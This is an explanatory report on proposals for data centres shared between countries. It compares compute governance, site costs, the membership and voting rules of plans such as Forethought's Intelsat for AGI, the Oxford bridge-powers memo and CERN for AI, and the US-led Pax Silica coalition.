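# Shared AI data centres between countries: who should belong, and whether members need the same values

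## What is a shared AI data centre, and why would states want one?

An AI data centre is a building, or group of neighbouring buildings, full of computer chips specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. A shared AI data centre is one where two or more states have rights of ownership, access or control. Some researchers and officials propose such facilities so that no single government or company decides how to build and use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies make those models today, in data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. The proposals differ on which countries should belong and what each member would get.

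### Chips, training runs and weights

The chips sit in racks, linked by high-speed cables so that thousands can work on one calculation. Cooling and power equipment around them keeps them running. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of these sites, treats several buildings as one data centre when they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The chips' processing power is usually called "compute".

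Compute is used both to train AI models and to run them. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. In a training run, the chips pass a batch of text or images through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this over a vast body of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

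To run a trained model, chips load its weights and compute an answer to each request. A single copy needs relatively little compute compared with training, but all the users of a popular model together may use many times what went into training it, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

This is why a thief would go for the weights. Whoever copies that file has the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Sastry and colleagues add that outsiders could hardly detect which computers a stolen copy runs on, and that cheap further training, known as fine-tuning, can make a model less safe. In a shared facility, the thief could be a member with staff already inside the building. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute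 RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. That judgement is two years old, but it suggests how hard the problem is even for a company that answers to one government.

### Why compute is easier to govern than software

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues based their case for governing AI through compute on four consequences of this: outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, regulators can count them, owners can refuse access to them, and very few firms can make them.

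Large sites look detectable. Epoch AI's analysts judged that one building at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had started operating, partly because satellite images showed its cooling fans running and cars parked outside (*Huawei Horinger*). Smaller sites look harder to detect. Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden capacity would be the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous models came to need less compute. Spreading training over many small sites would also weaken inspections, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

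Counting chips is useful because each type of chip has a known speed. A regulator who knows how many chips of each type a site holds can work out how large a training run the site could complete in a given time. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

AI chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear industry, to which it is usually compared. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

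Refusing access is the easiest of the four to get around. An owner can close a customer's account, and a government can forbid exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in chips with the processing power of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The range around that estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

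All of this depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous sites. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed that need.

### What the largest sites cost, and where they are

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the three sites with the most power and, for comparison, Horinger. The costs come from Epoch AI's pages on *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and Horinger, and from its *AI data centers updates*. Power means the capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads.

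| Site | Power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI's power figures are rough, and it expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also go out of date quickly, because the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,925 megawatts and a cost of $72.9 billion in early 2028.

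Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less compute than New Carlisle alone. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported large concentration of operational AI chips. Most governments that want a say over frontier AI therefore start with almost none of the hardware.

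### Five rights that "shared" can cover

Sharing could mean at least five things:

- ownership of the chips and buildings, including a claim on their value if the members sell up;
- choice of location, which settles whose law applies and whose police can reach the door;
- daily operation, meaning the staff who hold the keys and passwords and maintain the machines;
- access to computing time;
- a veto over training a model or releasing it.

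Companies already trade some of these separately. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and in May 2026 a competing developer, Anthropic, signed a deal to use all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page. Distance matters little because customers can reach many such systems through the cloud, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Calling a data centre "joint" doesn't specify any of these arrangements. Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special representative for investment, suggested a joint Russian, American and Chinese data centre in November 2026 but gave no location or capacity, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia, China and the US discuss joint data center* (2026).

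An invented example makes the separation easier to see. Arvania is rich but short of electricity. Belmora has spare hydropower and insists on hosting the site. Cortia is small and poor, but the other two trust its inspectors more than they trust each other. The three countries agree on the following terms.

| Right | Arvania | Belmora | Cortia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 80% | 20% | None |
| Choice of location | No | Yes | No |
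| Daily operation | No | Yes | No |
| Computing time | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Veto over training and release | Yes | No | Yes |

Arvania has paid for four-fifths of the facility but cannot enter it if Belmora closes the border. Cortia owns no chips and cannot start a training run, but it can stop a release. Belmora's technicians work next to the machines, which gives it more power than the last row of the table shows. If one of them copies the weights to a government computer elsewhere in Belmora, Belmora can run and fine-tune the model without asking the other two countries, even though they keep every right in the table. In any shared facility, a country's legal rights can differ from what its physical position lets it do, which is why engineers discuss kill switches and splitting weights between several holders.

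### Four purposes, and the rights each one needs

The simplest reason to share a data centre is to split the cost. Belfield expected that only the richest companies and states would be able to afford frontier training. European governments already pool money for supercomputers through EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, its member states and private firms, which now also covers AI sites. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes a plan under this scheme to link sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries, and puts the EU's investment target for AI capacity at €30 billion, which is of the same order as the cost of New Carlisle alone. A state that joins to save money needs a stake in ownership and a matching share of computing time. It can do without a veto, as small shareholders do, and it can let another country host the data centre if it trusts that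 country not to keep the chips. One plan borrows its structure from Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded by a group of countries in 1964.

Restraining a race between AI developers is harder. The fear is that rivals skimp on safety because each expects the other to get there first, and Belfield hopes that one joint project would be less adversarial than several national ones. For this purpose, a veto matters much more than shared ownership. But a veto inside the shared facility doesn't restrain a member that has an equally large private site elsewhere, so members would also have to give up their own biggest training runs or submit them to the same veto. Belfield's plan for a project led by the United States moves towards this. It begins with a pilot, grows, absorbs the remaining projects, and only then turns to agreements with adversaries. Until then, the race between the blocs continues,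 perhaps faster than before, since one side has pooled its resources.

Some governments may want a shared data centre mainly to check that others keep a promise, such as a treaty limit on the size of training runs. A known site with foreign inspectors inside gives better evidence than satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows one method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a plant with its blueprints during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. This method protects commercial secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

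The choice of site affects how well such checks work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping other kinds of computing out of the building, because power readings reveal little when unrelated machines draw from the same supply. It also advises against military bases, where an inspection could expose secrets unrelated to AI. So a state with this purpose needs a say over location and design and a role in daily operation, but it doesn't need chips or computing time. If it wants to stop violations as well as report them, it also needs the veto. Having the computing in one place makes stopping them easier because, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

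The fourth purpose is to give poorer states access to AI, which in principle requires only computing time. Belfield proposes that an international agency both promote access to AI and monitor safeguards, with advanced chips as the reward for taking part. But whoever runs the machines can cut a user off. Governments that can afford an alternative sometimes prefer a smaller system under their own control. Malaysia, a middle-income country, has budgeted the equivalent of $486 million for a government AI cloud, partly to keep classified and personal data away from foreign laws. In November 2026 the United States offered $50 million towards it (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*, 2026). Malaysia's regulator said the infrastructure would stay in Malaysia, under Malaysian law and custody, whatever part American firms played.

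These purposes call for different members, so the first question for any plan is who should belong. Sharing costs works best among rich countries that trust one another. A centre meant to slow an AI race would achieve little unless the competing countries joined, and they may be enemies. A centre meant to widen access has to admit countries that can contribute neither money nor chips.

The other question is whether the members must agree on values. Two governments can divide an electricity bill or count each other's chips while disagreeing about religion, free speech and the proper powers of the state. Training a model together requires more agreement, because somebody has to decide what the model will refuse to do and whose instructions it will follow. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the countries that host the data centres to shape "what values it contains", and they want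 those countries to be democracies. It is debatable whether joint control requires that much agreement, or only common rules that each member accepts for its own reasons.

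## Should membership be limited to the United States and its allies?

Several plans for shared AI facilities start with the United States and a small group of its allies. The case for this is mostly practical. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, making more requires machines and parts from allied countries, and a few of these governments already trust one another with intelligence secrets.

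The most detailed version is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium of 1964. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposed it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but readers can still use them to check who would control the project.

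### Nine founders and everyone else

Forethought's proposed founding members are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that already has arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Forethought chose the other four because the chip supply chain depends on them, which gives them "hard power when it comes to AI development". The Netherlands and Japan make advanced chipmaking equipment, and South Korea has advanced chip factories. The case for Germany is less obvious, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count its manufacturing expertise among the strengths of the allied supply chain.

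By that test, Taiwan should rank near the top, since it is home to TSMC. Forethought excludes it from the founding members to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could still buy in later as "Chinese Taipei". China could also join, but only as an ordinary member, because Forethought assumes the United States would never accept it as a founder. Ordinary membership would be open to any government, economic area or very large company that buys a stake and accepts the rules.

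Under the main rule, members would promise not to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approves and can verify that the training won't give the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. That limit is 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and the project could move it as algorithms improve. How much the promise restricts a country depends on its chips. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach the limit in just under three weeks, and the Horinger site in China would need about a year. Most of the other founders can't train at that scale today. The United States would give up its companies' private frontier runs, although the project would hire one or more of those companies to do its own training.

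A country that stays outside can still be "in good standing" if it has verifiably kept below the limit and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in products developed with AI, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. It doesn't get the right to buy frontier chips, which Forethought would reserve for members. A country that loses its good standing also loses all AI-related trade. The project decides by vote which countries are in good standing.

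Forethought imagines that the other democracies would first form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. They could offer money, talent and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, to sell them to China instead, or to build a rival project modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Forethought says such demands are far from likely today, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close.

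### Counting the votes

Under Forethought's proposal, votes in the project depend on ownership shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive another 10%, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

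Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include:

- the choice of the company that develops the AI;
- constraints on the model specification, the written rules for how the AI should behave;
- deployment of a model and release of its weights;
- the exclusion of a country that wants to join, and the standing of non-members;
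- amendments to the treaty.

The list does not include the size or timing of a training run. This is odd, because one of the main benefits Forethought hopes for is being able to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might cover pauses. If it didn't, the American government alone could decide whether to pause.

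If governments buy the whole 23%, the United States will need another 14.7 percentage points from other countries to pass a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15, so all nine together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need, and non-founders couldn't block them. Countries other than the United States hold 48% in total, so they could never act without it.

If companies buy the 23%, only the other 77% of the equity counts in votes, because companies' shares carry none. The United States holds 52 of those 77 percentage points, which gives it 67.5% of the votes. That is just above two thirds, so it can pass any major decision by itself. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares don't vote.

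The 10% of shares for outside countries in good standing may also carry no votes, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The table gives the American share of the votes in each case.

| Who has bought the 23% | If countries in good standing vote | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Governments and companies, half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
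| Companies, all of it (or nobody yet) | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Companies have to hold 22 of the 23 points for the United States to pass two thirds if countries in good standing vote, but only 12 if those countries don't.

In the body of its note, Forethought adds a second condition for major decisions: two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. The United States would then need five of the other eight founders, whatever its share of the votes. New Zealand's agreement would count as much as Germany's, and the support of the other four Five Eyes countries would leave the United States one founder short. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is probably a mistake, because Forethought presents the appendix as a more detailed version of the same plan. If states signed that text, then in the case shown in the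 bottom row of the table, the United States could act alone to amend the treaty, strip any country of its good standing, and drop the rule that the AI must not be loyal to a single country.

These percentages also assume that shares without votes are excluded from the total. If they are included, a major decision would need 66.7 points, and at most 67 could be cast in favour, because companies hold 23 points without votes and outside countries hold 10. Any founder with an average holding could then block the decision. The draft has no rule on this, so it could give the United States full control or give Canada a veto.

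### What Intelsat's members agreed to

Forethought borrowed the idea of weighted votes from Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose history it recounts in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system with other nations. The United States had the technology to build one alone, but it wanted partners because imposing a system on the world would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build or permit the ground stations.

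The United States negotiated only with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the United Nations, and that poorer countries would insist on one vote per nation. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

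Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 percentage points from its partners. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so the United States needed some European support as well. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without the Europeans. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

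The 1964 formula protected allies better than the new draft treaty would. It required 12.5 points of the vote to come from members other than the United States, however large the American share was. The draft treaty requires two thirds of all votes, which would give allies no protection once one member held more than two thirds. Copying the 1964 wording would fix this, with or without the clause about founders.

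The interim agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. Those talks began in 1969, the parties settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. They also created an assembly, alongside the bodies with weighted votes, in which every country had one vote. Membership had started with a small group of rich countries, but the permanent terms had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and many developing countries joined. The United States also gave up its demand that regional satellite systems stay forbidden.

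An optimist could read this as a timetable in which a narrow, American-dominated group agrees quickly, proves that the project works, and becomes broader and more equal within a decade. Forethought's draft similarly requires members to replace the first arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

A promise to renegotiate later looks weaker for AI than it was for satellites. The allies accepted a junior position in 1964 partly because all sides expected the American lead to shrink. AGI might widen that lead, and the United States could already have AGI by the time the new talks begin. Forethought accepts that growing dominance might make Washington less willing to trade away future influence. However, the United States depends on its allies far more for chipmaking than it did for satellites. This gives countries such as the Netherlands and Japan bargaining power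 today, but they would have less once the United States has all the chips it needs.

Intelsat's near-monopoly didn't last. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Telephone users benefited because competition forced prices down. But a shared AGI project would exist to control the pace of development, and it would lose that control if it gradually permitted separate systems.

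### Partnerships with fewer shared rights

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to bring frontier training into facilities with extensive security controls. The proposal does not include a table of members' votes. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful, as well as less adversarial and less open to misuse, than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. Based on 2024 trends, he thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. Such a run, whose costs the partners would share, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about 5 gigawatts of power (four times the capacity of Colossus 2) and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

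These comparisons support including allies, but they don't show that membership should stop there. It is easy for a project to be more legitimate than one run by a company or a single government. A project that included India or Brazil would presumably be more legitimate than the allied one too, though it might be less secure. Belfield's international agency would also cover outsiders, and a separate agreement would stop countries that failed its checks from importing advanced chips. Outsiders would have to follow rules to get hardware but would have no say in the project that trains the models, much like Forethought's countries in good standing.

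Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose an even looser arrangement, a "compute coalition" of democracies with no formal structure, whose members needn't agree on every part of AI policy. It would consist of US treaty allies plus India. Electricity is a large part of the reason for including India. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, while the allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. Members would speed up approval of one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests and do joint research on AI safety.

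Members of this coalition would get their influence from having data centres at home, where they can tax, inspect and regulate them, rather than from shares or votes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. That leverage may be worth more to a country like Australia than 2% of the votes in a project where the United States has 52%. But it is crude, because a government that switches off a data centre can punish a decision about a model without having any part in making it.

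Limiting the group to democracies also has a drawback, because it would exclude the United Arab Emirates. In Carnegie's cost model, the Emirates and the United States are the most attractive places to build, mainly because projects start running there soonest, after about 22 and 24 months respectively. A year's delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American site by about 5.5%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would therefore work with the Gulf states, but would not rely on them because of those governments' ties with China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates.

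One compromise is to have an inner and an outer circle. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) recommended keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while drawing in "swing states" through technology partnerships. The swing states would get computing capacity but would not host the training of the most capable models.

### The coalition Washington has already built

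The United States already leads a coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, whose membership fits none of these plans. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Between them, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* name sixteen that had joined the original seven by June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

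Countries participate to different degrees. Estonia is an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement but did not sign them. The Philippines is on The National's list of members, but *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reported in November that Manila still had a framework agreement to sign. The agreement would cover an industrial hub at New Clark City, the first site to be developed among the members. The project has drawn controversy over the displacement of farming and fishing communities.

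Pax Silica includes Qatar, Kazakhstan and the Emirates, which are not democracies. The members named in June do not include Canada and New Zealand, two of Forethought's nine founders. Analysts disagree on how Washington chooses members. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes a membership apparently based on what each country can contribute. *Pax Silica*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, found that political trust and perceived alignment counted for more than technological strength. It was written before the EU joined, when the EU and Canada were both absent and on bad terms with Washington. The EU's later accession suggests that membership depends partly on current relations with the American government, and a data centre shared for decades would need a more stable basis.

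On 15 November 2026, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Only five of Forethought's nine founders are among the signatories. They declared the protection of AI supply chains a shared task and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed so far. The declaration gives nobody equity, computing time or a vote. It uses the term "super intelligence", with a footnote that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

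It isn't clear how far any of this binds the American government. At a briefing in December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, gave few details when journalists asked what signatories would have to do, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. CEPA quotes the analyst Pablo Chavez, who objected that Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while it asked partners to coordinate their own export controls. Intelsat for AGI would fail quickly if its largest member sold exemptions like this, because they would weaken its main penalty, exclusion from AI trade.

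### A tenth of humanity with two thirds of the votes

The nine founding countries proposed in Intelsat for AGI have roughly a tenth of the world's population and would hold 67% of the equity. If India stayed outside the founding group in good standing, it would get about 1% of the equity, possibly without a vote. Forethought calls its own list "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is one nation making all the decisions.

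That defence depends entirely on what the United States would refuse. Intelsat's history supports Forethought's argument about speed, since a small group of allies reached agreement in two years. It gives less support to the idea that the United States must have a majority, because the Americans accepted a 40% share in the permanent agreements and stayed. But satellites mattered less to them then than AGI would, so this is only weak evidence that they could accept less than a majority again.

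A separate complaint is that the United States would dominate even if the founders were more representative. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. It reasons that each member fears losing power to the others and will demand checks, and that the median democratic leader is much less likely to want a dictatorship than one picked at random. But here the American government, rather than the median leader, has the deciding vote on ordinary matters. On major ones, the allies depend on the clause about six founders out of nine, which they should value above a few more percentage points of equity. Besides votes, Forethought would give every founder access to kill switches and a part of the encrypted model weights.

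Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy answer more bluntly that allied doubts about American reliability are understandable, but that American technology, capital and leadership are indispensable. That may be true, and it explains why allies would join, but it doesn't reassure them that the United States will be reliable once they have.

An allied project would leave out China, and Forethought lists racing or conflict with China as a possible drawback compared with a project led by the United Nations. One of its answers is that a large lead would let the project slow down when it needs to. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. To get that lead, Forethought proposes funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts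 that in exchange for more control over when to stop.

A larger membership makes a lead in AI easier to lose. Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of adding countries. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader went further, arguing that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The nine founders are a compromise, since five have long experience of keeping shared secrets and the other four were included for their factories.

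The other answer is to offer outsiders profits, access and trade in return for staying out of the race. Intelsat offers little guidance on whether this would work. The Soviet Union built a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. But Soviet satellite technology lagged and most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so Moscow had no strong reason to compete. China is the second-largest AI power and has far more electricity than the United States. Its government would see a bloc that included most of its rivals preparing the largest training runs in history, with half the computing on American soil. Forethought's terms might still attract Beijing if it could count on them, but under the current draft China would give up its largest training runs in return for benefits that members could withdraw by a vote.

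## Could countries build one without the United States and China?

Under the plans led by Washington, every other country joins as a junior partner. Those countries could instead build a shared facility without the United States or China. They have money and researchers, but together they hold only about 18% of the world's AI compute, so anyone proposing such a facility has to explain how they would catch up.

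*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) claims that countries could build a shared AI data centre without the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo in November 2025. The memo's 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

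### Dependency or weakness

The proposed members are "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial research talent, data and computing infrastructure, but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. The memo doesn't list them, but Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom would presumably qualify. So would the United Arab Emirates, if capability were the only test. But the partnership is also meant to protect "democratic values", so it is unclear how the founders should treat a capable autocracy.

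Abecassis and colleagues begin by arguing that any country adopting American or Chinese models becomes dependent on a supplier that could copy its data, raise prices, hold back the best versions or cut off the service. Avoiding foreign models for this reason, they argue, would leave the country weak because its rivals will use them in industry, science and war.

Abecassis and colleagues compare four options for countries that depend on foreign AI. Importing closed models is cheap at first but leaves the dependency in place. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind in some capabilities and more than six months behind overall, and governments might forbid their release once they became dangerous enough. If each country backs its own company, each pays for the same infrastructure. Only the fourth option, a multinational partnership, gets good marks for competitiveness,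 sovereignty and cost. The researchers assigned these marks themselves, so the comparison is more a summary of their argument than evidence for it.

The economic reasoning for sharing is sound, though. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so each extra partner reduces what the others pay. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, but each country can pay for its own users. If ten countries split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million, not much more than Malaysia has budgeted for its government cloud.

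### The price has already gone up

That $6.6 billion is the memo's projection for the most expensive training run of 2028. The full series follows, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

The projections in the right-hand column now look too low. Epoch AI puts the cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion, nearly seven times the projection for 2026 and almost twice the one for 2028. The comparison isn't exact, because the projections cover only chips, servers and networking. But even if a third of New Carlisle's cost went on buildings and power, the remaining $26 billion would exceed the 2028 figure two years early. Abecassis and colleagues warned that their method was unreliable and cited much higher forecasts by others.

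Their count of chips has become outdated just as quickly. In October 2025 they counted 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States and 1,079,000 in the United States. The true totals were higher, because the count came from a database of known clusters, but Colossus 2 alone now has 1,475,000.

A large coalition could still afford a frontier site. The EU's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, and New Carlisle would cost about 0.2% of that. However, the chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the projected costs cover only one cluster and one run, while a leading developer may need several runs a year. The members would therefore have to fund the project permanently, and its cost could double from one budget to the next.

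The memo's argument that bridge powers could "call home" a large proportion of the field's leaders is weaker than it looks. It is based on a count of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 of whom either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. But the count includes anyone who grew up in France or India and has spent twenty years in California, and it doesn't show how many would move back. Highly cited professors also aren't necessarily the people who know how to keep a hundred thousand chips working on one calculation.

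The members would share the cost of cleaning data and having experts label it, work that companies now pay for privately. They could also add datasets from their own industries.

### Few rules about who decides

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, with other sites linked to these facilities. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive licences to the models either in proportion to their contributions or on equal terms. Countries could take part at different levels, from founder to research partner. Member states would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders would have enough autonomy to act quickly.

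The memo by Abecassis and colleagues is much vaguer than Forethought's plan. It doesn't specify shares, votes or a rule for breaking deadlocks, because they didn't want to pre-empt the founders' choices. That is reasonable for a short memo, but it leaves out the hardest part. Without a member as dominant as the United States, disputes over where to put the core facilities would have no obvious winner. The members would also have to agree on a strategy, since the memo suggests funding many small experiments and only a few very large training runs.

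### CERN for AI

A European proposal gives more institutional detail. Politicians including Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, have called for an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that belongs jointly to its member states. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes how one might work. The institution would aim to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, and would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget for basic research into questions such as how models reach their answers.

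The first members would be countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and trusted partners. Among these partners, the Centre singles out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as natural founders. All three have strong AI research and could pay a substantial part of the cost.

Membership would have tiers. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and cloud-based products. Entry criteria could include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. Strategic decisions, including admissions, could require supermajorities of both all full members and the founders. The Centre leaves both thresholds to negotiation. Members could also suspend or expel one another for offences such as passing on technology without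 permission.

A board of national political representatives would have the final say. The Centre chose politicians over scientists because it expects governments to seek influence anyway and would rather have them do it openly. Two independent expert panels would advise the board. One, on scaling and deployment, would help write the safety framework and check that staff followed it. The other, on mission alignment, would draft a plan for changing the institution's rules as AI advances. For instance, if a model reached a certain level of danger, stricter vetting or an extra approval would apply automatically. Management would make day-to-day decisions, so that governments couldn't steer grants to their own industries.

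The legal form would be a joint undertaking, a kind of research and technology body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Negotiating a treaty for an intergovernmental organisation like the original CERN would take years, whereas EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC hired only 21 of the additional staff it wanted in 2023, which left it with 36 people. The bigger drawback for countries outside the EU is that a body created by EU law admits them on the EU's terms, while a treaty would let Canada or Switzerland negotiate as an equal.

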